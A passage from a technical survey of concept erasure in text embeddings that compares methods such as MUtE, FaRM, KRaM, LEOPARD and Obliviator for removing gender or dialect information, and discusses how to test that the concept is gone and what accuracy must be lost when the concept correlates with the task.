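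On new biographies, the maps moved only the vectors that a small trained network classified as men's. The network predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy. The table shows the TPR gap of a linear profession classifier, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Encoder | Original | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
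| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

On BERT, matching the covariances reduces the gap by 40% and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. But the table only measures the fairness of one linear classifier, and a nonlinear probe might still predict gender from the same vectors.

### Exact maps between finite sets

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* examines which erasers remove a concept completely and still reach the ceiling of H(X | C) bits. It assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each occurring in only one class, so a vector determines its class.

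Such an eraser exists only if all classes have the same list of probabilities, up to order. Then it can send each vector to any code with the same probability under Q, as long as no two vectors of one class share a code. The paper calls these maps perfect erasure functions. If all vectors in a class are equally likely, a random one-to-one assignment is enough.

When the lists differ, the method makes the map random. With two equally likely vectors for women and three for men, a deterministic eraser would have to discard everything. But take the men's distribution as the target and send

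- the first of the women's vectors to code 1 with probability ⅔ and to code 2 with probability ⅓
- the second to code 3 with probability ⅔ and to code 2 with probability ⅓.

Each code then has probability ⅓ in both groups. If the groups are equally large, this eraser keeps about 1.13 bits, and the upper limit is 1.29 bits.

In general, the method looks for the random map from each class to Q that loses the least information, known as a minimum-entropy coupling. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. For Q, the method uses a class distribution or the result of a numerical search, whichever keeps more information.

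On simulated data with matching lists, the method reached the upper limit on utility without leaking the concept. It also leaked less than FaRM and KRaM at similar utility when erasing gender from GloVe and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. Those two tests relied on density estimates because the true distributions were unknown, which may explain a slight loss of utility. The theory fits a fixed vocabulary better than biographies, because an assignment between known vectors gives no rule for mapping a new one.

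### Keeping the information but scrambling it

An eraser can meet both conditions and still ruin the representation. Suppose women's biographies produce the vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 for nurses, teachers, lawyers and surgeons, men's produce 11, 12, 13 and 14 for the same professions, and all eight vectors are equally likely. If the eraser leaves the women's vectors as they are, it can map the men's vectors one-to-one onto the codes 1 to 4 in 24 ways. All 24 make the code independent of gender and keep 2 bits of information about the original vector, the most possible under that independence. Only one, subtracting 10 from the men's vectors, gives every man the same code as the women in his profession.

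| Professions with the same code for men and women | Number of maps | Best profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 1 | 8 | 62.5% |
| 0 | 9 | 50% |

If a code stands for one profession among women and another among men, a classifier that sees only the code is right half of the time. The loss can be worse on yes-or-no tasks. If male nurses swap codes with male teachers, and male surgeons with male lawyers, a classifier can do no better than chance at telling whether someone works in medicine. The theorem that Simai and colleagues prove for their autoencoder doesn't rule out such swaps.

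This problem barely changes a common measure of utility. Both *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* and Saillenfest train a network to rebuild X from Z alone and report its squared error. If the eraser subtracts 10, the best reconstruction of X is z + 5, halfway between the two candidates, with an error of 25. If it reverses the order of the men's codes, no profession matches, but the error rises only to 26.25. Most of the error comes from the distance between the two classes, which any complete eraser has to hide.

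Continuous distributions have the same problem. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for translation between two kinds of image. A normal distribution stays the same when mirrored around its mean, so matching distributions alone doesn't distinguish a correct translation from a mirrored one. A network trained this way might turn a handwritten 4 into a rotated 3.

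Shrestha and colleagues prove that one correctly matched pair is enough to identify the right map if each input coordinate influences only some of the outputs, in a suitable pattern. They find that ten or fewer pairs are usually enough in practice for images of 128 × 128 pixels. Biographies with the gendered words swapped could provide such pairs for text, although BERT vectors may not have the sparse structure that the proof requires.

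### How MUtE moves the classes

Saillenfest proposes MUtE (maximum utility-preserving erasure), an eraser that extends the class-wise one-to-one maps to continuous vectors. It builds on *Iterative Gaussianization* (Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo, 2011), which describes a technique for turning any continuous distribution into a standard normal one.

Each round of this technique first rotates the data and then replaces every coordinate x_d by

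Φ⁻¹(F_d(x_d)),

where F_d(x_d) is the share of the data below x_d and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The median goes to 0, for example, and the value that exceeds 97.7% of the data goes to 2. After this step, every coordinate on its own is normal.

Laparra and colleagues split the remaining distance from the standard normal distribution into two parts: how far the individual coordinates are from normal, and how strongly they depend on one another. The coordinate-wise step removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. After the next rotation, some of the dependence appears as deviations from N(0, 1) in individual coordinates. For example, if two correlated coordinates each follow N(0, 1), rotating them by 45 degrees gives them different variances, which the next coordinate-wise step can correct.

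They also point out that there are infinitely many ways to transform a distribution into a normal one, and that the same region of the transformed space can mean something different under each. This didn't matter for estimating densities, which was their goal, but it matters for erasure. If women's and men's vectors each went through their own series of rotations, both sets could end up standard normal without any correspondence between them.

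MUtE therefore shares the rotations and keeps only the coordinate-wise step separate for each class:

1. Train a classifier to predict the concept from X.
2. Rotate all vectors to the principal axes of one class, taking the classes in turn from round to round.
3. For each class, estimate the functions F_d from the training texts that truly belong to it, using histograms with 1,000 bins.
4. Transform every vector with the functions of the class that the classifier predicted for it.
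5. Return to the second item, until a probe on validation data scores no better than chance.

A new text needs no concept label, because the classifier predicts one. The procedure took 70 rounds on biographies, 100 on GloVe and 150 on DIAL. These numbers are low compared with the minimum for random rotations. Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* that random rotations need at least (D + 1)/2 rounds to standardise a normal distribution in D dimensions, which would be 385 for BERT vectors. Principal axes are more efficient and would need only one round for a single normal distribution. MUtE also only has to make the classes coincide, which can happen before they become normal.

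### The preference for translations

The first round maps the median of each class to zero on every coordinate. If the classes have similar, roughly symmetric shapes, this is almost the same as shifting one class by the difference between the two centres, which is the mean matching of Singh and colleagues. In the four-profession example, the medians are 2.5 for women and 12.5 for men. A vector's code depends on its position relative to its own class's median, so men and women in the same profession get the same code.

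Later rounds bend the vectors further but tend to preserve these correspondences, because every class undergoes the same rotations and every coordinate-wise function is increasing. Saillenfest justifies the preference with evidence that language models often encode concepts as directions, so that changing a text's gender shifts its vector by roughly the same amount whatever else the text contains.

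This remains an assumption for any particular encoder. If 11 stood for male surgeons and 14 for male nurses, the same shift would give male nurses the code of female surgeons. The least-movement rule of del Barrio and colleagues would produce the same error. Saillenfest warns that applying MUtE without checking the geometry can have unpredictable effects.

### When the classifier is wrong

The theory behind MUtE assumes that every class can produce vectors anywhere in the space and that a classifier never errs. These assumptions can't both hold exactly, because you can't tell for certain which class produced a vector if several could have. Saillenfest treats the perfect classifier as an idealisation and analyses the effects of classification errors.

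Suppose women's vectors follow N(−2, 1) and men's follow N(2, 1), and the classifier predicts "man" above zero, which is right 97.7% of the time. One round of MUtE adds 2 to every vector classified as a woman's and subtracts 2 from the others. A woman's vector at 0.5 should go to 2.5, but the classifier misclassifies it as a man's, so it goes to −1.5. Errors like this move the upper tail of the women's distribution into its lower half, and the lower tail of the men's into its upper half. A probe that guesses "woman" below zero is then right 52.3% of the time.

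The leak grows with the overlap between the classes. If they overlapped enough that the classifier was right only 88% of the time, about how well probes predict dialect on DIAL, one round would leave the new probe with 61% accuracy. Further rounds can reduce this, but the classes are no longer guaranteed to converge.

A misclassified vector can also lie outside the range of the class it is assigned to. If one of its coordinates is lower than in any training vector of that class, F_d is 0 there and Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. MUtE prevents this with a density floor, which gives every histogram bin a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰. Across 1,000 bins, the floor adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the total probability, so it hardly affects correctly classified texts. The out-of-range coordinate then maps to a value between about −6.4 and −5.2, which is finite but still an obvious outlier.

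Saillenfest expresses the damage as a penalty that counts against each round's progress towards the normal distribution. It averages, over the misclassified texts, the logarithm of the ratio between the density of the true class and that of the predicted class. With the floor α, the penalty is at most of the order of

ε · D · ln(1/α),

where ε is the share of misclassified texts. For 768 coordinates and α = 10⁻¹⁰, that is about 17,700 for each misclassified text. The floor thus rules out an infinite penalty, but the bound is far too loose to guarantee erasure, and Saillenfest relies on experiments to show that the method works.

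### Results

Probes trained on MUtE's output scored 53.2% on gender in the biographies and 50.2% on dialect in the DIAL tweets, both within half a point of chance. They also fell to chance on GloVe and on GPT-4 embeddings of online comments, where the concept was one of five religions. The next table shows how much task information remained and how fair the resulting classifiers were, with the parity difference summed over all task labels.

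| Dataset and eraser | Task accuracy | TPR gap | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
| Biographies, FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 0.314 |
| Biographies, KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 0.285 |
| Biographies, MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |
| DIAL, original | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| DIAL, FaRM | 73.3% | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| DIAL, KRaM | 73.1% | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| DIAL, MUtE | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

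MUtE's profession accuracy is 15 to 19 points higher than that of FaRM and KRaM, but lower than the autoencoder's 74%, which comes with a gender accuracy of 56%. On tweets, MUtE does slightly worse than FaRM and KRaM on all three measures. Dialect is harder to predict than gender to begin with, so more tweets go through the wrong map, and dialect may also fit the assumption of a simple shift less well.

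The parity difference of 0.391 on biographies doesn't fit with complete erasure. With a difference that large, someone who knew only the predicted profession could guess gender with about 60% accuracy in a balanced group, so the probe at 53.2% evidently missed part of the signal. LEOPARD's rank-250 projection had almost the same profession accuracy and parity difference, but its probe scored about 60%. MUtE's procedure may make such misses more likely, because it stops as soon as a probe fails. The probes in the final evaluation were also trained for at most 20 passes through the data.

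On GloVe, the correlation between word similarities and human ratings was 0.70 before erasure and 0.71 after MUtE. It fell to 0.53 with FaRM and 0.33 with KRaM. MUtE's score is the best of any method here that brings gender prediction close to chance. However, two words from the same class go through nearly the same map, so only pairs from different classes test whether MUtE has aligned the classes correctly. Words also kept only 19% of their nearest 1% of neighbours.

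Applying 70 rounds to the 98,344 test biographies takes 18.7 seconds. Saillenfest trained an ordinary neural network to imitate the finished map, which cut the time to 2.1 seconds without lowering profession accuracy, and gender prediction stayed at chance. MUtE can handle only one discrete concept at a time.

Because each class's map is invertible, MUtE can also apply the inverse of the men's map to a woman's erased vector, which gives a counterfactual vector for the same text with the other gender. When Saillenfest turned such vectors back into text for 628 short biographies, 85% of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 65% for the mean-and-covariance map and 46% for a plain shift. The MUtE texts also differed more from the originals. For example, one placed a mathematician's college in South Carolina instead of Pennsylvania.

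## How can one tell that the concept is gone?

Obliviator, LEOPARD and the conditional autoencoder all push a kernel penalty towards zero during training, and their developers then check that probes fail to recover the concept. Neither result proves independence. The quantity that would settle the question is the total variation distance between the two class-conditional distributions P and Q. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

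TV(P, Q) = max over S of (P(S) − Q(S)).

Any classifier for two classes amounts to a set S of vectors for which it guesses the first class. If the classes are balanced, its accuracy is

½P(S) + ½(1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½(P(S) − Q(S)).

The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½TV. The best S contains the vectors that are more likely under P than under Q. In the two-Gaussian example, S is the interval |x| < 1.36 and TV is 0.826 − 0.503 = 0.323, so the best possible accuracy is about 66%.

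### A small penalty with large leakage

MMD gives a lower bound on the total variation distance but no upper bound, so a large MMD proves leakage. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that MMD is at most a constant times the total variation distance. For a Gaussian kernel the constant is √2, because the values of a witness function of norm 1 can differ by at most √2. In the two-Gaussian example, the squared MMD of 0.094 implies a total variation of at least 0.217, so some probe must reach at least 61% accuracy.

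A small MMD gives no such upper limit. Suppose x follows N(0, 1) over all texts, and the line is divided into stripes 0.5 wide that alternate between class A and class B. Anyone who knows where the stripes are can identify the class every time, so the total variation distance is 1. But with a bandwidth of 1, close to what the median heuristic would choose, squared MMD is only about 0.000004. That is more than 20,000 times smaller than in the two-Gaussian example, where the best probe is wrong a third of the time.

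The kernel averages over distances of about one bandwidth, which covers two stripes. In Fourier terms, the two distributions differ mainly at a frequency of about 6.3, while the kernel gives nearly all its weight to frequencies below 3. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) shows that, under certain conditions on the kernel, there are clearly different distributions with an MMD below any given positive threshold. A bandwidth of 0.1 would detect these stripes, with a squared MMD of 0.19, but would miss stripes a tenth as wide.

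Finite batches make the problem worse. In a batch with 4,096 texts from each class, sampling noise moves the unbiased estimate of squared MMD by about 0.0002, or 50 times the true value for the stripes. Detecting them with this kernel would take several hundred thousand texts per class. A better estimator can't remove the noise entirely. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) derives limits for any estimator of MMD or HSIC, using distributions whose densities deviate from a common one by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore only halves the smallest deviation that any estimator can reliably detect.

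No finite sample can rule out stripes finer than the spacing between its points, unless one assumes that the distributions are smooth. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the two distributions after smoothing both at a chosen resolution. An eraser could use the same idea by adding noise to its output. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the striped data would lower the best possible accuracy from 100% to about 51%, but it would also blur any useful content at the same scale.

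### Testing on the training data

An eraser removes the differences between classes in its training sample, including accidental ones, so testing it on that sample overstates how well it works. Linear erasers such as LEACE are the extreme case. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a "probe-to-chance" audit, which trains and tests a logistic regression probe on the vectors used to fit the eraser. After LEACE, the class means in that sample are exactly equal, so the best such probe makes the same prediction for every vector, and LEACE passes the audit regardless of how well it works on new texts.

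The difference can be large. Suppose vectors have 768 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 in both classes, and the class means are 4 apart. A linear eraser deletes the direction between the two sample means. With 500 texts per class, this direction is off by about 24 degrees, and a linear probe could reach 79% accuracy on new texts. With 100,000 texts per class, the probe could reach about 52.5%. Elazar and Goldberg found the same pattern in a neural encoder: dialect was easier to predict from its vectors for unseen tweets than for its training tweets.

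Akbari and colleagues use training accuracy differently, checking whether a flexible probe trained on Obliviator's output can at least fit its own training examples. They argue that if it can't, the two groups' vectors must overlap, and that this failure is better evidence of overlap than a plot in which the groups look mixed. The training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell to near chance as erasure progressed. But a network can also fail to fit its training data because the optimisation has gone wrong, and Akbari and colleagues came across such a failure themselves.

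### Which probe?

Akbari and colleagues trained an encoder with four hidden layers in a single stage, without Obliviator's repeated steps. Neural probes with two hidden layers then predicted gender no better than chance. On the same vectors, a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest margin in a kernel's feature space, reached about 80% accuracy using a narrow Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of about 0.22. Akbari and colleagues then used their eigenvalue problem to reduce the number of dimensions and trained the neural probes again, and the probes matched the support vector machine. The original vectors therefore still contained information about gender, although someone who used only neural probes on them would have reported complete erasure.

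The probes behind published results vary widely:

- Saillenfest and Lemberger use the standard network from the software library scikit-learn and train it for at most 20 passes through the data. By default, this network has one hidden layer of 100 units.
- Akbari and colleagues train a network with two hidden layers of 128 units three times and a support vector machine with seven settings, and report the highest of the ten accuracies.
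- Simai and colleagues use five hidden layers of 128 units and up to 200 passes, with a learning rate 30 times that of Saillenfest and Lemberger. They report the highest accuracy from three random starts.

More layers do not always make a stronger probe. In an ablation on BERT biographies, Akbari and colleagues compared their ten probes with a five-layer network and with random forests of 100 decision trees, limited to depths of 15, 20 or 25. The original ten gave the lower trade-off curve throughout, meaning they found more gender information at the same profession accuracy. Simai and colleagues chose five layers because that was the strongest probe in their own search, so the best choice apparently depends on the eraser.

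Simai and colleagues also probed their autoencoder's output with a four-layer network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each text the most common label among the training texts most similar to it.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, DIAL-Mention | Dialect, DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
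| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On DIAL-Mention, leakage is 2.8 points when measured with the network and 7.2 with nearest neighbours. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the kind of probe. That holds for the comparison with other erasers, but the two estimates of how much dialect remains differ by a factor of more than two. Nearest neighbours respond to local structure, so the classes may still differ in fine detail that neither the penalty nor the network picks up. On DIAL-Sentiment, however, nearest neighbours are the weakest probe and do worse than a constant guess. An auditor using only one kind of probe would therefore have missed something on at least one dataset.

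Taking the highest of many accuracies can slightly overstate leakage. On a test set of 8,000 tweets, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.56 points. If ten useless probes made independent errors, the best would score almost a point above chance by luck. Leakage below a point on DIAL could therefore be luck, but 7 points is far outside this range.

Avitan and colleagues also warn about probe accuracy below the majority-guess baseline, which can be a form of leakage. kSAL's 44.5% on GloVe may be an example. They rank erasers by the absolute gap between the probe's accuracy and the baseline, and report the sign of the gap separately to show whether an eraser has pushed accuracy too low.

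A task classifier can serve as an additional probe with no extra work. Half the sum of the parity differences over all professions is the total variation distance between the predictions for men and for women. Predictions computed from Z can't differ more between the groups than Z itself does, so this number is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This is why the parity differences of LEOPARD and MUtE could reveal gender information that the probes had missed.

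Minimum description length is less helpful, and in Saillenfest and Lemberger's results on GloVe it moved in the wrong direction. When they reduced the rank of the standard projection from 50 to 25, the probe's accuracy on binary gender fell from 54.1% to 51.1%, which indicates better erasure. The description length also fell, from 28.3 to 19.3 kilobits, which would indicate worse erasure. As on the biographies, overfitting by the probe probably inflates the description length, and does so less when there are fewer dimensions.

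### The permutation test

A statistical test of independence needs no trained probe. Simai and colleagues computed the exact HSIC between Z and the dialect label on held-out tweets, with a Gaussian kernel on Z. They then shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed HSIC each time. Shuffling destroys any real dependence, so these values show what chance alone produces. The test rejects independence if the original value is among the highest 5%. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples at each of three sizes, and the table gives the number of rejections.

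| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention, frozen BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Mention, autoencoder | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, frozen BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, autoencoder | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If Z were independent of dialect, the test would reject independence in about one subsample in 20, whatever the subsample size. The probability of 13 or more rejections would be less than one in a trillion. The erased vectors therefore still depend on dialect. Testing only 1,000 tweets would have shown no sign of this dependence, because a test that fails to reject independence may have too few examples.

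The remaining dependence is much weaker than the original. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment, even when Simai and colleagues compared the upper end of the range for the erased vectors with the lower end for frozen BERT. But HSIC is a squared distance, so on DIAL-Mention the distance between the mean embeddings fell by a factor of about 9. Leakage fell less. Akbari and colleagues' probes were about 80% accurate on frozen BERT vectors, 30 points above chance, and the nearest-neighbour probe was still 7 points above chance after erasure.

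On DIAL-Sentiment, no probe was more than a point above the majority guess, yet half of the larger subsamples show dependence. The unequal classes can explain this. When 63.1% of tweets belong to one class, a probe gains accuracy only where the evidence for the other class is strong enough to outweigh the imbalance. Suppose class A in the two-Gaussian example made up 36.9% of the texts and class B the rest. The best classifier would then score 64.9%, less than 2 points above the majority guess, while the same two distributions give 16 points of leakage when the classes are balanced. A small gap above the majority guess is thus weaker evidence of erasure on DIAL-Sentiment than on DIAL-Mention. Training and testing the probes on a balanced sample would make the two results comparable.

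"Full" removal in this literature therefore means that particular probes, or a particular test with a given number of examples, did not detect the concept. The autoencoder's vectors, for example, pass the test with 1,000 tweets but fail it with 5,000. The test also uses the same kind of kernel as the training penalty, so it is likely to miss the same fine differences. Failing the test is good evidence that the vectors still depend on the concept, but passing it is weak evidence that they don't.

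### Attackers who know more

Probes normally use only the erased vectors, but an attacker may also know how the eraser works. Simai and colleagues tested this case on internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with the toxicity of the prompt as the concept. They compared three affine maps with their autoencoder, which decodes each erased state with a new label. The affine maps were mean matching, mean-and-covariance matching, and activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the state. They trained new probes on the altered states, then undid each affine map with its exact inverse and trained probes on the restored states.

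| Method | Toxicity accuracy, altered states | After undoing the map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Autoencoder | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse) |

Probes reached 86.8% accuracy on the original states, where chance was 50%. Mean-and-covariance matching appears to remove the most information about the concept, but reversing it recovers nearly all of that information and brings accuracy back to 84.9%. An invertible map can't change the best possible accuracy, so a good enough probe would have scored at least that on the altered states too. The probe scored 13.6 points lower, which measures how much it missed. Reversing the map therefore also checks the probe, and it shows an error several times larger than the leakage reported for most erasers on biographies.

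Mean matching and activation addition made toxicity easier to recover than from the original states. They probably moved toxic and non-toxic states differently, which adds a new difference between them.

The autoencoder has no exact inverse because it compresses each state into 512 numbers. This doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a map to fewer dimensions can still give every actual text a different code. Toxicity can also still be predicted with 77.1% accuracy, well above chance. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable if the states keep their content, because the prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, but topic doesn't explain the remaining 5.7 points.

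An attacker may instead know a second fact about the person. The earlier code that groups female nurses with male surgeons is independent of gender, but anyone who knows the person's profession can infer their gender from it. A full test of independence would not detect this, because Z is independent of C overall and depends on it only within each profession.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests for this with attackers that receive a second, two-valued label together with the erased vector. Its authors train both a linear attacker and a neural one. The linear attacker has to use the same direction for both values of the second label, so it would fail on the nurse code, while the neural attacker can learn that the code has opposite meanings in the two professions. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other,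 which is 0.5 for guessing. The share of the leakage that survives erasure is then

(AUROC after − 0.5) / (AUROC before − 0.5).

For a hiring system that stores the applicant's profession anyway, this is the more realistic attacker.

### Why scores differ between papers

The same eraser can score quite differently in two papers, partly because the original representations and the data differ. For DIAL, Saillenfest and Lemberger use DeepMoji vectors, while Simai and colleagues use frozen BERT vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger keep 4.5% of their tweets for testing, or about 8,000, but Simai and colleagues needed 100,000 held-out tweets for the 20 subsamples of 5,000 in their permutation test. Akbari and colleagues even split the biographies differently for fine-tuned and frozen BERT vectors, in each case to match an earlier paper.

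Reimplementing a baseline changes its scores too. Saillenfest and Lemberger wrote their own versions of FaRM and KRaM and list the published results beside their own. Utility here means neighbourhood overlap on GloVe and task accuracy elsewhere.

| Eraser and data | Concept accuracy, published | Concept accuracy, new version | Utility, published | Utility, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM, GloVe | 53.9% | 52.7% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
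| KRaM, GloVe | 52.6% | 53.7% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| FaRM, biographies | 55.6% | 58.8% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| FaRM, DIAL | 54.2% | 53.7% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| KRaM, DIAL | 54.0% | 53.7% | 72.4% | 73.9% |

The differences are small, but the gaps between the methods are small too, so some comparisons change. On GloVe, KRaM erases more than FaRM according to the published numbers and less according to the new ones. FaRM's lead of 2.4 points in sentiment accuracy on DIAL disappears in the new numbers. The versions differ by more than random noise, since the published FaRM vectors for GloVe span 247 dimensions and the new ones span 295.

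Training settings such as LEOPARD's batch size can matter more than the choice of method. For the cascaded projection of rank 150, reducing the batches from 8,192 biographies to 512 raises gender accuracy from 55.9% to 63.8%. A researcher who reran LEOPARD with smaller batches to fit a smaller graphics card could therefore report, in good faith, more than four times the leakage.

Papers also differ in how they report repeated runs. Saillenfest and Lemberger average five, Akbari and colleagues report the lowest curve of three, and Simai and colleagues report the best of five, although they say they follow Akbari and colleagues' protocol. If the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst of three is 0.85 below it. The last two conventions would therefore give results for the same method that differ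 by about two standard deviations on average. Some erasers vary enough between runs for this to matter. For example, at rank 400, the gender accuracy of LEOPARD's cascaded projection has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

Even the hardware can change a result. When Simai and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen model on two types of graphics processor, 232 of 1,000 generated texts differed, so they compare generated text only within a single run on one processor.

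Avitan and colleagues propose a fairer way to compare erasers that stop at different points. They limit how much an eraser may reduce accuracy on a control concept, which it is supposed to preserve, and for each method take the training step with the strongest erasure within that limit. A method has no score on a dataset where it can't stay within the limit. They therefore report how many datasets each average covers, since a low average over a few easy datasets is weaker evidence than the same average over all the datasets.

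## What must be lost when concept and task are correlated?

Even a perfect eraser may have to remove useful information when the concept is correlated with the task, as gender is with profession. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated how many errors a classifier must then make, at least, if the representation is fully independent of the concept.

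### The base-rate bound

For a yes-or-no task, let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, the shares of the two groups for which the correct answer is yes. Suppose a classifier predicts yes for a share q of a group with base rate b. Only wrong predictions can make q differ from b, so the error rate in that group is at least |q − b|. If Z is independent of C, q is the same in both groups, and the two error rates sum to at least

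|q − b₀| + |q − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

Suppose the base rates are 30% and 70%, with 100 people in each group. The two groups' error rates must sum to at least 40%, so accuracy can't exceed 80%. A classifier can reach this limit by predicting yes for 50 people in each group. It then identifies all 30 positives in the first group, along with 20 false positives, but only 50 of the 70 positives in the second. Independence therefore creates a TPR gap of 29 percentage points, whereas a perfect classifier would have none.

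The classifier could instead predict yes for 30 people in each group. It would then make no errors in the first group and 40 in the second. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that at least one group must have an error rate of half the base-rate difference or more, and gives equal error rates as an alternative aim.

The bound limits the sum of the two groups' error rates, so when the groups differ in size, overall accuracy can be high even if the smaller group's error rate is also high. If the second group made up only 10% of people, the second classifier would be 96% accurate overall but wrong about 40% of that group.

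When some of the concept remains in Z, the bound falls by the total variation distance between the two class-conditional distributions. For equally large groups, this distance is twice the leakage that the best possible probe would find. Accuracy is therefore at most

1 − ½|b₀ − b₁| + leakage,

so each point of leakage raises the limit on accuracy by one point.

The same argument works for more than two task classes if we replace the base-rate difference with the total variation distance between the two groups' label distributions. On the original BERT biographies, the distance between a classifier's profession predictions for men and women is about 0.285, half the summed parity difference. If the true professions differ by about as much, independence from gender limits accuracy to roughly 87%. Accuracy before erasure is about 80%, so the limit alone doesn't require any loss on this benchmark.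 Some loss may still be unavoidable, because a classifier can use gender as a clue to the profession when the rest of the text is ambiguous.

Zhao and Gordon illustrated the bound with US census records from 1994. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They trained a network against an adversary that predicted gender, and varied the weight of the adversarial loss.

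| Adversary's weight | Parity difference | Sum of error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

The last column is the base-rate difference of 0.197 minus the parity difference. Errors increased as parity improved, as Zhao and Gordon expected. However, more than three-quarters of the total increase came from raising the weight from 5 to 50, which barely changed parity. Most of the added errors at the highest weight therefore came from the training method, not from the bound.

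### Skewed training data

Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between concept and task by changing the share of each dialect within the two sentiment classes of the DIAL-Sentiment tweets. In the 80% setting, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad tweets were in African-American English. They applied unsupervised Obliviator to DeepMoji vectors of the tweets. The table gives sentiment accuracy before erasure and at two stages of erasure.

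| Stage | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Dialect accuracy at 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Dialect accuracy at 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Removing most of the dialect information lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point on balanced data, but by almost 15 points in the 80% setting. In that setting, erasure also made the sentiment classifier fairer, reducing its parity difference from 0.375 to 0.067.

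If the test tweets had the same 80/20 skew and the dialects were equally common, the base rate for "happy" would be 80% in one dialect and 20% in the other. Full independence would then limit sentiment accuracy to 70%. With 5 points of dialect leakage remaining, the limit would be 75%, well above the 57.8% that Obliviator achieved.

The test tweets were probably balanced, though, in which case these limits don't apply. If they had been skewed, the classifier could have used dialect as an additional clue to sentiment, and its accuracy before erasure should have risen with the skew, but it fell by 3 points.

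The fairness figures also indicate a balanced test set. When happy and sad tweets are equally common in both dialects, the parity difference can't exceed the root-mean-square TPR gap. All 16 pairs of values that Akbari and colleagues report stay within this limit. In the 80% setting before erasure, for example, the parity difference is 0.375 and the TPR gap is 0.382. If the test set were as skewed as the training set, a classifier with the same accuracy and TPR gap would have a parity difference of about 0.51, assuming it made symmetrical errors on the two dialects.

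Skewed training data can still reduce accuracy on balanced test data. In the 80% setting, someone who knows only a tweet's sentiment can guess its dialect with 80% accuracy, so an eraser can't remove dialect without also removing some sentiment. To make "happy" predictions equally common in both dialects with the fewest errors, a classifier could misclassify three-quarters of the happy tweets in African-American English. These tweets make up a quarter of a balanced test set, so accuracy would be limited to about 81%. This limit, too, is higher than the accuracy before erasure, so it can't explain a fall to 57.8%.

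Akbari and colleagues attribute the worse trade-off to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of HSIC. The estimate is biased relative to a balanced population, but dialect and sentiment are dependent in the distribution that Obliviator trains on, and more tweets with the same skew wouldn't change that. The penalty acts on sentiment as well as dialect, and the unsupervised objective has no term that specifically protects sentiment. This probably explains much of the loss beyond what the bounds require.

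Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training examples so that the base rates become equal. This would remove the correlation between sentiment and dialect from the penalty, but the user would need sentiment labels.

### Losing only the correlated part

An eraser should ideally lose only the content that is correlated with the concept. The simulation by Simai and colleagues, in which one of three hidden quantities is increasingly tied to the concept, tests their autoencoder on this point. They drew the quantities u₁, u₂ and u₃ independently from N(0, 1) and computed a score

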